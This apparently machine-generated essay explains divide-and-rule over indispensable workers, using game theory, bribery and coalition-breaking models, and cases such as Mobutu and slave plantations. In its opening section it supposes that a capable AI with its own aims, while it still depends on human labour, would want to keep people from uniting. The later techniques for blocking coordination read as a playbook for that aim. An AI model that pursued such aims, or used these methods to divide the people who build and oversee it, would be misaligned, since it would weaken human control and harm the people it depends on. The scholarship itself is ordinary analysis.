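# Divide and rule over subordinates whose labor is indispensable

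## Why is a group that cannot be replaced still weak one person at a time?

Divide and rule is the practice of holding power over people by keeping them from acting together. It has a special use for a ruler who lives off his subjects' work. A Caribbean planter could sell or punish any one enslaved worker and still bring in the sugar, but if the whole workforce stopped, the cane rotted in the field. Colonial governments depended on their subjects in much the same way. Xypolia notes in *Divide et Impera*, a study of British imperial methods, that local people made up most of the empire's armies and colonial services.

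A ruler depends on the work of indispensable subordinates as a group but can replace any one of them. They have joint leverage, which is the power to win concessions by withholding work or obedience at the same time, but each has almost no leverage alone.

The question now also arises with artificial intelligence. A very capable AI system with its own aims might still, for some time, need people to build its chips, run its power stations and repair its machines. Such a system (a dependent AI) would have the same reason the planter had to keep those people from uniting.

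### Ten operators

Suppose ten operators keep a plant running. The plant stops only if at least four leave at once, and the owner can replace any single operator within a day. The threshold, the smallest number of people who must withhold work at once to hurt the ruler (here the owner), is four.

The operators can stop the plant only if at least four of them leave at once. Any four of the ten would be enough, and there are 210 possible groups of four. But if one operator quits on Monday, another on Tuesday and so on, the owner fills each place by the next day and never has fewer than nine people at work. After ten days the entire original staff has left, and the plant has never stopped. Three who walk out together can't stop it either, because the other seven can run it until replacements arrive.

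An operator who goes to the owner alone and asks for a raise is threatening one short-handed day. A staff can be vital as a whole without each member being vital, though it is easy to assume otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this kind of mistake, taking what is true of a group to be true of its members, a fallacy of composition. The entry is mainly about a version of the mistake that concerns motives. A group may have an interest in some result, even after counting the burden of achieving it, while no single member has an interest in taking on a share of that burden.

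### Two different reasons to stay at work

Suppose all ten operators want a raise and believe that a walkout of four or more would win it. Whether anyone walks out depends partly on who gets the raise afterwards.

In a simple numerical example, an ordinary day at work on the old terms is worth 3 to an operator. Walking out and winning is worth 4, but walking out with too few others is worth 0, because the owner hires someone else. If the raise goes to everyone, an operator who stays at work during a successful walkout does best, with 5, because they earn wages throughout and also get the raise.

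| What the operator does | Fewer than three others leave | Exactly three others leave | Four or more others leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stays, and everyone gets the raise | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Stays, and only those who left get the raise | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first case, everyone gets the raise if the walkout succeeds. Leaving beats staying in only one column, where exactly three others leave and the operator's own choice is pivotal, meaning it decides whether the walkout succeeds. If more than three others leave, the operator does better by staying, and if fewer do, an operator who leaves loses the job without winning the raise. If the nine colleagues decide independently and are all equally likely to leave, the chance that exactly three do so is at most about 27 percent, however likely each is to leave, which is too small to make leaving worthwhile. All ten operators can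 reason this way, and all ten stay at their posts on the old wage.

This is the collective action problem, in which each person may do better by holding back even though all would gain if all acted. John Stuart Mill defended a legal limit on the working day because, even if every worker preferred nine hours to ten, each would be better off working the extra hour if most others did not. Olson (1965) generalized the point in *The Logic of Collective Action*, arguing that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. Olson thought this held even when everyone agreed about both the goal and the method, and concluded that most trade unions cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership.

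According to Ostrom, the argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", a fair label for its starkest version. That version overstates the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a lot of collective action takes place, even in large groups whose members barely know each other, possibly because people have motives besides self-interest. Olson also exempted small groups, where some voluntary action may well occur, though usually less than would be best for the group. Ten operators are a small group. If four of them could identify each other, and each were certain of the other three, each would be pivotal and none could free ride on the rest. Much of what a ruler does to such a group makes more sense as a way to keep those four from finding each other.

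If one detail changes, so that only those who walk out get the raise, staying is worth 3 whatever happens, and nobody gains by letting others do the striking. Every operator would walk out if sure that three others would too, but they may all stay because they are not sure. This is the coordination problem. Its standard model is the stag hunt, based on Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to bring down a deer, though any of them could catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, sets the payoffs for two hunters at 4 each for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, since neither hunter would gain by switching alone. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. In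 Skyrms's account, the hunters lack trust in each other.

With ten operators, the decision to walk out depends heavily on how many must leave to stop the plant. Suppose the payoffs are unchanged and each operator thinks every colleague has the same independent chance of leaving. If four departures are enough, an operator should walk out once that chance passes about 39 percent. If all ten must leave, the figure is about 97 percent. David Hume had the intuition long before anyone calculated it. He wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand people hardly can.

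The two problems call for different remedies. Where people hold back because they would get the raise anyway, reassurance does not help and may make things worse, since an operator who is certain that five others will strike has even less reason to join them. It takes a penalty for staying in or a reward for coming out. Where people hold back out of doubt, a penalty is often unnecessary and information can be enough: a show of hands, or a pledge that binds nobody until four have signed it. (A strike fund helps with doubt too. If it lifts the payoff of a failed walkout from 0 to 2, the two-person stag hunt needs a confidence of only one half.)

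Real workforces usually face a mix of two problems. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and the other is the stag hunt, in which each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Skyrms shows how time can turn the first into the second. In his two-person example, two cooperators get 3 each per round and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Suppose that after every round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Two players who cooperate until betrayed can then expect 7.5 each over the whole run. A player who always defects against such a partner gets 4 once and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7, so betrayal is no longer the better choice. Against a player who always defects, however, cooperating until betrayed yields 4 and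 always defecting yields 5, so the game has become a stag hunt. This change happens only if the chance of another round is above one half. For workers, this suggests that a crew who expect to be together for years mostly have a problem of trust, and that a ruler who keeps moving people in and out can bring back the prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve.

### Four ways to keep the threshold out of reach

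In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) study these same two games but add a third party who does not play and who is harmed if the players cooperate. The methods they describe for that third party include sabotaging communication, paying bribes and imposing penalties. Rulers of indispensable subordinates could also choose who worked together and who had authority over whom. Bribes and penalties work the same way when they reach only some of the group, so counting them as one method leaves four in total.

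The simplest way to keep such a group divided is to block communication. People still want the same things, but they have less confidence in one another. In the ten-operator case, that confidence only has to fall below 39 percent for the tactic to work. South Carolina's slave code of 1740, passed the year after an uprising, barred enslaved people from using drums and horns, which they could use to signal over a distance.

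A ruler can get a similar result without silencing anyone by deliberately placing together people of different origin or language, who find it harder to combine because they cannot easily talk or do not trust each other. Writers on slavery have long said that planters did this with Africans from different regions, though how far they planned it is in dispute. Some of Skyrms's results may help explain why this could work. In models where people meet at random, or only meet fixed neighbors, a population playing the stag hunt spends nearly all its time hunting hare rather than cooperating to hunt stag. Cooperation spreads when people can choose their partners, because the stag hunters find each other, do well, and attract imitators. These results come from simulations and proofs about pairs, not from studies of plantations, but they suggest that controlling who meets whom could help a ruler.

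A ruler can also promote some workers above the rest. On plantations, for example, drivers were enslaved people put in charge of gangs of enslaved workers. Promotion reduces the number of people who might join a walkout, but the threshold for success stays the same. If three of the ten operators will never walk out, each of the other seven must be about 55 percent confident that each remaining colleague will join, up from 39 percent. A promoted worker can also hear about a planned walkout and tell the owner the same day.

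Finally, selective offers are rewards or threats made to some members of a group but not others. Hawaii's sugar planters, for instance, paid workers of different nationalities different wages for the same work. Even a small offer can be enough when each person expects the others to accept.

Some rulers profit from divisions they did not plan. The sociologist Georg Simmel distinguished the third party who merely enjoys a quarrel between two others, the *tertius gaudens* or "rejoicing third", from one who causes the quarrel in order to dominate both. Xypolia adopts Posner's definition, which requires that a single actor face several others and intentionally exploit their problems of coordination or collective action. By that definition, a planter who bought whomever the next ship brought, and so ended up with workers who shared no language, was merely lucky. The workers would still have found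 it just as hard to combine. But intention matters a good deal for predicting what a ruler will do once chance no longer keeps the workers divided. Xypolia thinks Britain divided its colonies deliberately, separating religious, racial or linguistic communities from one another and local elites from the mass of the people.

### The maxim and the chain

The Latin phrase for this strategy, *divide et impera*, has no undisputed author, according to Мущинина (2022), *Об источниках и семантике политического правила divide et impera*, a Russian conference paper on its sources. People often credit it to Philip II of Macedon, though he would have had little reason to coin it in Latin. Brewer, in *Divide and Govern*, an entry in a Victorian dictionary of phrases, attributes it to Machiavelli, who did advise a captain to split the enemy's forces, but he was writing about armies. The phrase appears in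 English around 1600, and writers of the next few decades treated it as a commonplace. The English jurist Edward Coke recorded a retort to it, addressed to Parliament: "You would be invincible if you were inseparable." The retort added that the proverb fails because a ruler's authority rests on the consent of those who obey.

About a century before Coke's book came out, the French writer La Boétie asked why, if that is so, anyone goes on obeying. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (2013 edition), he wondered how whole nations could suffer under one tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He was probably 16 or 18 when he wrote it, according to the French national library's catalogue entry, *Discours de la servitude volontaire*, and the full French text appeared only in 1576, after his death.

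His answer was that a tyrant is kept in place by five or six people who have his ear and share the plunder, rather than by guards and soldiers. Six hundred people profit under those six, and the six hundred keep six thousand more, to whom they give provinces and the management of money. Below them come a hundred thousand, and then millions, all holding on to the same cord. The numbers are rhetorical, but the mechanism is definite. Each intermediary gets rank, pay or protection in return for controlling others, and stands to lose it if the person above falls. He thought that almost as many people end up finding tyranny profitable as would welcome freedom. He compared using some subjects to control the rest to splitting a log with a wedge cut from the same wood.

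He thought the intermediaries had made a bad bargain. A ploughman only has to do what he is told, but a favorite must guess the ruler's wishes and can lose everything if the ruler's mood changes. He thought the ruler was in danger too, claiming that most earlier tyrants were killed by their closest favorites, who had seen how the tyrant treated the others.

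## How can a ruler break up a coalition with selective offers?

La Boétie described a tyrant who bought his favorites with a share of the plunder. Economists and legal scholars have since worked out how much such offers cost, how many people a ruler has to pay, and when he can get the same result for free.

Posner and colleagues use "divide and conquer" loosely for several related mechanisms. The motive for abandoning cooperation is safety in a stag hunt and a quick gain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An outsider who wants cooperation to fail can strengthen either motive, and under Skyrms's numbers this may take little effort.

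Suppose that in a stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. If an outsider promises one hunter a little over 1 for hunting hare, hare becomes that hunter's best choice whatever the other does. When the second hunter hears of the offer, that hunter gives up on the stag too, without being bribed. Threatening to fine the first hunter a little over 1 for hunting stag works just as well, and if the hunter gives in, nobody has to collect the fine. In Skyrms's repeated game, betraying a loyal partner leaves a player only 0.5 worse off, so a single payment of just over 0.5 is enough to induce it.

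Dividing people can benefit outsiders. Posner and colleagues also apply their taxonomy to antitrust law, where the people who fail to cooperate may be members of a price-fixing ring.

### The price of certainty

The ten operators now have new payoffs. Each operator who leaves gains 10 if enough leave to stop the plant and loses 4 if too few do. Those who stay get 0 either way, the same as on an ordinary day at work.

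The owner wants to be certain that the plant keeps running, and can pay operators to stay. Operators who are sure the walkout will succeed give up 10 by staying, so the owner has to offer each of them a little more than 10. With that offer, they do better by staying, whatever they expect the others to do.

If the threshold is four, the owner has to pay seven people, because paying only six would leave four who could still stop the plant. In general, the owner has to pay *n* − *k* + 1 people, where *n* is the size of the group and *k* is the threshold. The remaining *k* − 1 operators get nothing. They can see that they are too few to stop the plant and that they would each lose 4 by leaving.

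| Threshold | People the owner must pay | Total cost (just over) | People who stay unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 70 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 40 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

So the actions that need nearly everyone are the cheapest to break and the hardest to start. With these payoffs, leaving makes sense only if the walkout has at least a 29 percent chance of success. If colleagues decide independently, reaching that chance requires each of them to have about a 21 percent chance of leaving when the threshold is four, and about 74 percent when it is nine.

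Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, reached the same kind of result for committees. In his main example, a developer wants to buy a green area that three neighbors own together. The sale would hurt all three equally, and two votes are enough to approve it. If the developer can only make simple offers like "vote yes and I will pay you", she has to compensate two neighbors in full. Similarly, if a walkout takes four of ten workers, the owner needs seven to stay and has to compensate all seven.

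Seven payments of 10 make the outcome certain, but an owner who would settle for good odds can spend less. Paying three operators costs 30 and has the same effect as promoting them. It raises the confidence each of the other seven needs before stopping work, here from 21 to about 32 percent, which may be enough to keep them on the job.

It can also be cheaper to bribe more people than necessary. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) consider committee members who all dislike a proposal, each by a private amount between 0 and 1. There are three members, and the proposal needs two votes to pass. To be sure of winning with two bribes, the buyer has to pay 1 to each, or 2 in total. If she makes the same offer to all three, just over 8/27 each is enough, for a total of about 0.89. Members accept less when all three are bribed because each knows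 that their own vote probably won't decide the outcome. The result holds even when the members settle on the stable outcome that gives the proposal the worst chance.

Their formula makes a big difference in the case of the ten operators, but only if a successful walkout benefits everyone, including those who stayed at work. Suppose it does, and that each operator values it at an amount between 0 and 10 that only they know. Paying seven operators enough to be certain they will stay still costs 70. Offering all ten just under 1.9 each costs about 19, provided that they all reason in the same way. This saving disappears if only those who leave get the raise, because operators who stay then lose the raise even when their own choice doesn't affect the outcome.

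### Offers that cost nothing

The owner pays nobody if the operators already expect a walkout to fail. Anyone who expects to walk out alone also expects to lose 4, so all ten stay and their expectation proves correct. An owner who has broken the last three walkouts may not have to spend anything to stop a fourth.

More strangely, a ruler may be able to break up a group for almost nothing even when its members start out confident. In Dal Bó's more complicated version of the offer, the developer promises each neighbor a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the sale if that vote turns out to be pivotal. If the other two neighbors vote the same way, the third can't change the result and gains a penny by voting yes. If the other two split, a yes vote causes the sale, but the developer makes up the whole loss and adds a penny. Each neighbor therefore does better by voting yes, whatever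 the others do. When all three vote yes, no single vote is pivotal, so the developer owes no compensation and gets the land for three pennies.

The neighbors gain nothing by promising each other to vote no, because each does better by breaking the promise, even if the others keep it.

The owner of the plant can do the same thing if a successful walkout would raise everyone's pay. He promises each operator a penny for staying, plus 10 if exactly three others leave. All ten stay, and he owes ten pennies. If only those who leave would get the raise, he has to promise the 10 whenever three or more others leave, because an operator who stays while five others win would otherwise miss out on 10. If everyone accepts, no walkout succeeds, and he again owes only the pennies.

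The scheme works only if the owner can see what everybody did and the operators believe that he would pay. Dal Bó assumes that the outsider keeps her promises, and suggests that one who deals with many committees over the years would want a reputation for doing so. An owner whose plant has just stopped may not have the money. The scheme also fails if the ruler needs every person, because then each one is always pivotal.

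Shame can also raise the price. Suppose each neighbor would lose 10 from the sale and another 2 in the neighborhood's good opinion if seen voting for it. The developer then has to spend at least 6 rather than three pennies, because she has to compensate all three for the shame whether or not anyone is pivotal. Among the operators, shame raises the price only if it is stronger than the fear of a failed walkout. If an operator would lose 4 by joining a walkout that fails and 6 in friends' respect by working through it, the owner has to pay at least 2 to each person he keeps at work, and this time he actually pays it.

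Secret voting also helps. If the developer can see only whether the proposal passed, she can't reward a pivotal vote, and the price rises again to full compensation for two people. Workers can't walk out of a plant in secret, but they can hold a secret ballot on whether to strike.

### Unequal pay for identical workers

A ruler who relies on intermediaries has the opposite problem, since he needs them to act together on his side. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, found that the best way to reward such a team can be to pay its members unequally, even if they are identical.

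Imagine that two equally able foremen have to keep the plant open during a walkout. The plant is certain to stay open if both make an effort, but the chance falls to one half if only one does and to one quarter if neither does. Effort costs each foreman 1, and the owner pays bonuses only if the plant stays open.

A foreman who is sure the other will work needs a bonus of just over 2 to work himself, because his effort then raises the chance of getting it by one half. If he thinks the other will slack, he needs just over 4, because his effort raises the chance by only a quarter. With equal bonuses of 3, both may work or both may slack, depending on what each expects the other to do. The owner can rule out slacking by offering each foreman just over 4, or about 8 in total. He can also do it for about 6 by offering one just over 4 and the other just over 2. The first then works whatever the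 other does, and the second works because he knows the first will.

Winter also showed that tiny differences between people can lead to large differences in their rewards under the best scheme. Two workers with very different pay may therefore be almost equally useful to the ruler, who only needs one of them to be someone the others can count on. The scheme depends on the ruler knowing fairly well what each person wants. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that equal offers may work better when group members differ widely in ways the buyer can't see.

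### A bribe that nobody collects

So far the owner has made his offers before anyone moved. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003) also let the ruler respond after a challenge has begun. They wanted to explain how rulers who rob almost everybody and have very few supporters can stay in power for decades.

Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, say miners and farmers. Each group acts as a single unit, and neither can remove the ruler without the other. In every period, the ruler first announces taxes and payments, which can differ between the groups. Either group may then ask the other to help remove him. Before the second group answers, the ruler can make a new offer. If the second group agrees to help remove him, he permanently loses power, and the two groups govern together without taxes. If it refuses, he carries out the new offer for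 that period and then returns to his old policy.

People work less when taxes are higher. In the simplest version, with two equally productive groups, a group taxed at rate *t* gets (1 − *t*)² per period, net of the effort of working, and the ruler collects 2*t*(1 − *t*) from it. (These formulas set the paper's elasticity of labor supply at 1 and the square of productivity at 2.) An untaxed group gets 1. The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50 percent, when he takes 0.5 from each group and leaves each with 0.25.

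Suppose the ruler taxes both groups at 50 percent, and the miners propose to overthrow him. He offers the farmers a period without taxes, which is worth 1 to them. He adds the 0.5 he raises from the miners and any outside money *F*, such as foreign aid. If the farmers accept, they get 1.5 + *F* now and 0.25 in every later period. If they join the miners instead, they get 1 in every period, starting now. Taking the bribe therefore gives them 0.5 + *F* more now and 0.75 less in every later period.

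How they weigh the two depends on their discount factor, β, which is the value today of one unit due next period. One unit in every later period is worth β/(1 − β) today, so the farmers take the bribe if

0.5 + *F* ≥ 0.75 × β/(1 − β).

Without outside money, this holds only if β is 0.4 or less. If *F* is 1, which is as much as the ruler collects from both groups together, the limit rises to about 0.67. (The formula printed in the paper for two equal groups leaves out a term, and would give 0.5 and 0.75.)

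The miners and the farmers each know that the ruler would buy off the other group, so neither makes a proposal. He goes on taxing both at the rate that brings in the most revenue and never has to pay the bribe. The outside money only had to be available, so he can spend it on himself.

If the groups are more patient than this, the ruler has to lower his taxes until overthrowing him is no longer worth the trouble:

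| Discount factor | Highest safe tax rate, no outside money | Ruler's tax income | Highest safe tax rate, outside money of 1 | Ruler's tax income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.83 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 0.40 | 40% | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 0.11 | 9% | 0.32 |

The ruler survives in every row of the table, though he gains little if his subjects are very patient and he has no outside money. When his usual tax rate is below 50 percent, he can also punish a group that challenges him by raising its tax. He can't make that threat at 50 percent because he already collects as much as he can.

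Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a period in the model is the time for which a group stays in favor, so a discount factor (β) of 0.4 is not as absurdly low as it would be if a period were a year. For people who value each year 5 percent less than the one before, β falls to 0.67 when a period lasts about eight years, and to 0.4 when it lasts about 18. Few bribes last that long, so the numbers, taken literally, suggest that a ruler can impose the maximum only if his subjects are very impatient or he has a lot of money from other sources. He would also do better if the groups doubted that they would govern without taxes after he fell, but the model leaves out this doubt.

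Income from natural resources is a less reliable means of dividing the groups than foreign aid, because the groups would inherit it if they removed the ruler. He can promise the farmers all of this period's mineral income, while joint rule would give them half of it in every period. The promise is worth more to them only if the discount factor β is below one half. The groups' poverty usually helps him, because he needs less aid to divide them when they have less to gain from freedom.

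The paper contradicts itself about inequality between the groups. According to its abstract, inequality helps the ruler, but the introduction and the detailed analysis conclude that it makes his worst policies harder to sustain. The analysis is right for the game as described. Suppose the miners are 50% more productive than the farmers, with average productivity unchanged. The miners now lose 1.08 a period to the maximum tax, and the ruler can raise only 0.32 from the farmers to bribe the miners. Without outside money, the limit on β falls from 0.4 to about 0.23. If β is above that but no higher than 0.6, he has to lower the miners' taxes while still taxing the farmers at the maximum. The paper suggests this may help explain why Botswana, with its powerful cattle owners, and Mauritius, with its sugar planters, avoided this kind of rule.

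The order of moves matters a lot, as Acemoglu and colleagues admit in a footnote. If both groups have already agreed to act and the ruler can then choose which one to bribe, he will pick the weaker. With the same numbers, the limit on β rises to 0.6, so inequality now helps him. They consider their own version more plausible for national politics. In a workplace, the version where the ruler chooses often seems closer to the truth, since an owner facing a strike can usually decide whom to approach.

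### Mobutu's changing officeholders

The paper's main historical case is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo (which he renamed Zaire) from 1965 to 1997. In the 1970s, 15 to 20 percent of the state's operating budget went directly to him. His own ethnic group was small, and he kept the army weak because he could never fully trust it. He relied on the Belgians and the French when he needed effective troops.

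Mobutu controlled the people around him largely by moving them in and out of posts. In his party's first decade, he reshuffled its top body, the Political Bureau, a dozen times. Nobody but Mobutu was a member throughout, and only six people appeared on at least half of the membership lists. Of the regime's 212 leaders in those years, 29 went straight from their posts to prison, and Mobutu removed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty. He also kept some high offices vacant so he always had something to offer.

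A fall from favor under Mobutu was often temporary. Nguza Karl-i-Bond opposed Mobutu in the 1960s, then joined him and became foreign minister. In 1977 the regime accused him of treason and sentenced him to death. Two years later he was prime minister. By 1981 he was in exile, where he wrote a book attacking the regime, and by 1985 he was Mobutu's ambassador in Washington. His career must have made it hard for conspirators to know who would still be an opponent a year later.

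Acemoglu and colleagues tell a similar story about Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961. He kept signed, undated letters of resignation from all government employees, and some officials arrived at work to find that he had filled in the date. Between 1942 and 1947, there were 32 resignations from the 19-member senate.

Both cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it. The model has two groups of producers, and nobody in it ever collects a bribe or is punished for challenging the ruler. Mobutu and Trujillo constantly rewarded and punished people, mostly officials, who look more like La Boétie's favorites than like miners or farmers. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that a version with some uncertainty would produce actual punishments, but they did not build one. They also say that Trujillo had no great mineral wealth or foreign aid, the two sources of money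 they emphasize in Mobutu's case. Both men do fit the model well in one respect, since it requires a ruler who can favor or ruin particular people at will.

### What people make of an unexpected offer

In these models, the outcome depends heavily on what people believe about offers made to others. The farmers know what the ruler is doing to the miners, but an operator whom the owner approaches privately may not know what he has told anyone else.

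In *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015) examined this problem in a market. A seller pays some customers to sign exclusive contracts, so that a cheaper rival can't find enough buyers to make entry worthwhile. The customers are in much the same position as the operators. If enough of them refuse to sign, only those who refused benefit.

Suppose everyone expects the owner to pay seven operators 10 each and the other three nothing. He then privately offers 1 to one of the three. If this operator still believes that the seven have their full payments, he expects the walkout to fail, so it makes sense for him to take the 1. The owner can now drop one of the seven and save 9. Since he has a reason to depart from the plan, the operators shouldn't have expected him to follow it. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer get the same result if the operators are more suspicious and assume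 that the owner has chosen all his other offers to suit himself given this one.

The plan survives if operators interpret an unexpected offer in certain other ways. For example, an operator who gets a low offer may refuse it if they assume that everyone else got the same one, so the owner gains nothing by trying. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer call the beliefs that the plan needs strong and unrealistic. Their objection doesn't help the workers much, though, because secrecy undermines only the kind of division that the owner has to pay for. Everybody may still give in for nothing because they expect the others to, and that outcome holds up whatever they believe about an unexpected offer.

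A ruler who wants to pay only some people should therefore do it openly, or by a fixed rule that he can't easily go back on. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that public announcements and clear criteria for payment are reasons why unequal contracts exist in practice. A published scale of ranks and privileges would have the same advantage.

People also have to judge whether a threat against someone else concerns them. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) considers an attacker who can attack two victims one at a time. The victims do better by fighting together than by surrendering, but worse by fighting alone. The second victim sees the first attack, and whether the first victim fights back, before deciding whether to join in, so it doesn't have the usual fear of being left to fight alone. Its only reason to stay out is that the attack might have nothing to do with it.

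Suppose that victims who fight together still lose one time in five, and that fighting does a fifth as much harm as defeat. The second victim should then help if the chance of being next is above 40 percent. Suppose also that the attacker's gain from each victim could be anything from 0 to 1, and that everyone knows the first victim is the more tempting target. If an attack is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds 0.2, an attack on the first victim means there is a 67 percent chance that the second is worth attacking too. If the gain must exceed 0.6, the chance is only 25 percent, so the second victim can reasonably stay out, and the first, left alone, surrenders.

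Attacks that harm the attacker or shock people are thus rarer, but they can be better at dividing people, because bystanders assume the attacker had a special reason. If an owner who has never dismissed anyone dismisses two organizers, the rest of the staff may be less alarmed than if the owner did so every month. Che and colleagues add that the attacker will want to describe the first target as exceptional, while early victims will want to convince the others that they too will be attacked.

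### Raising the price

Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, looked for remedies in a setting where people can sign contracts with each other. Several plaintiffs are suing one defendant, and the fixed cost of going to court is easier to bear together. The defendant makes them separate take-it-or-leave-it offers and gets them to settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. The problem gets worse when there are more plaintiffs, when the defendant approaches them one after another, or when the plaintiffs make the offers.

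They found that the plaintiffs can do better through payments to each other, voting rules, and covenants not to accept unequal offers. The ten operators can use all three. If nine of them have to leave for the walkout to succeed, the owner can break it by paying two people just over 10 each. The other eight stand to gain 80 between them, so they could promise each of the two up to 40 extra. The owner would then have to pay more than 50 apiece, or more than 100 in total. A rule that nobody settles until all ten agree leads to about the same total because the owner has to satisfy everyone, but it also lets one stubborn operator block a deal that the other nine want. Dal Bó recommends a similar rule for committees, giving every member the right to insist on a unanimous vote.

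The covenant is the simplest of the three. If the operators bind themselves to refuse any offer that the owner doesn't make to all ten, he has to pay just over 100 to be certain of keeping the plant open. That is five times the old price when the threshold is nine, but less than one and a half times when it is four, so the covenant most helps the groups that were cheapest to break. It has to be enforceable, because an operator who gets a private offer of 11 still gains by taking it unless the others can find out and impose a penalty larger than the gain.

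## When do people resist together in experiments?

People sometimes turn down a bribe that a purely selfish person would take. Economists have measured how often, mostly with a game that the political scientist Barry Weingast devised in the 1990s to study how citizens can restrain a ruler.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a game with a leader and two responders. If the leader leaves both responders alone, he gets 6 and they get 8 each. If he takes from one, the victim loses 6, but half of that is wasted, so the leader gains 3 and passes 1 of it to the other responder, the beneficiary. He can also take from both and share nothing, which gives him 12 and leaves them with 2 each.

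The responders see what the leader has done and decide, at the same time, whether to pay 1 to challenge him. He fails only if both pay, in which case he gets 0 and they get 7 each. If he has taken from only one of them, their payoffs are:

| | Beneficiary stays quiet | Beneficiary challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Victim stays quiet | Victim 2, beneficiary 9 | Victim 2, beneficiary 8 |
| Victim challenges | Victim 1, beneficiary 9 | Victim 7, beneficiary 7 |

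A selfish beneficiary never challenges, because he loses 1 if the victim stays quiet and 2 if the victim joins in. The victim can work this out, so he doesn't challenge either. If the leader takes from both responders, they are in a stag hunt, and each should challenge if there is more than a one in six chance that the other will. A leader who takes from only one gets 8 instead of the 12 he could get by taking from both, but he is sure to get it if the responders are selfish.

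Weingast thought repeating the game could protect the responders. Suppose once either fails to challenge, the leader takes from both in every later round. A beneficiary who stays quiet gets 9 now and 2 in each later round, while one who joins the victim in challenging gets 7 now and 8 in each later round. Challenging is better as long as a payoff in the next round counts for at least a quarter as much as one in this round.

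### Promises that bind nobody

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, gave students new partners every round to test the game without repetition. When the responders couldn't communicate, leaders left both of them alone only 7 percent of the time. In other sessions, the responders could send each other nonbinding messages about whether they intended to challenge. Leaders then left both alone 25 to 37 percent of the time, depending on whether the responders exchanged messages before or after the leader's move. Rigdon and Smith (2010) replicated the finding that messages make leaders take less often.

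If everyone were selfish, the messages should have made no difference. Cason and Mui think that some people dislike what the leader does enough to give up money to stop it. A beneficiary who feels this way still doesn't want to challenge alone, so the two responders need to coordinate, which a message can let them do. The beneficiary's message is more informative than the victim's, because every victim wants help, while a beneficiary who plans to keep the bribe gains nothing by promising to resist.

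The results fit this explanation well. Across the four versions of the game with messages in the 2012 paper, there were 2,312 cases in which a leader took from one responder and shared with the other:

| Who signaled an intention to challenge | Cases | Both then challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

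In 73 percent of cases, victims signaled that they would resist, and beneficiaries did so in 32 percent. Even when both signaled that they would resist, at least one of them backed out about 40 percent of the time.

The leaders in these cases knew that the responders were exchanging messages but couldn't read them. In the 2007 experiment, Cason and Mui also tried letting leaders read the messages. The responders then sent different messages, and the leaders used what they read to choose whom to take from.

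### The leader has a memory too

For the 2012 paper, Cason and Mui recruited another 378 students at Purdue and Monash universities and kept the same three people together for several rounds. Each session had three leaders and six responders, who never changed roles. The instructions used the terms "Person 1" and "earnings squares" and never mentioned leaders or victims. The table shows average results from round 21 onward, when the players had some experience. Its first row comes from the 2007 sessions.

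| How long partners stayed together | Leader took, no messages | Leader took, with messages | Both resisted division, no messages | Both resisted division, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Random, 8 rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Exactly 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| All 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

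Repetition alone clearly reduced the taking only where partners stayed together for all 50 rounds, and even there leaders took two thirds of the time. In the groups of random length, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and broke up the groups on an 8. The chance of another round was seven in eight, far above the one in four that Weingast's argument requires, yet leaders took almost as often as they did from strangers. Results varied widely across the six random-length sessions without messages. Leaders took only 40 percent of the time in one session and at least 93 percent of the time in each of the other five.

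The resistance rates in the table understate what the responders achieved. Responders resisted mostly in their first few rounds together, and where they won, the leader often stopped taking. Later attempts to take therefore came disproportionately from leaders of groups whose responders had already given up, which lowered the overall rates.

Cason and Mui argue that repetition has a weak effect because leaders can also learn from earlier rounds. A beneficiary who resists may become the next victim. She will then depend on the former victim, who is now getting the bribe and may be selfish. Even a beneficiary who would gladly pay to stop the leader may not want to take that risk.

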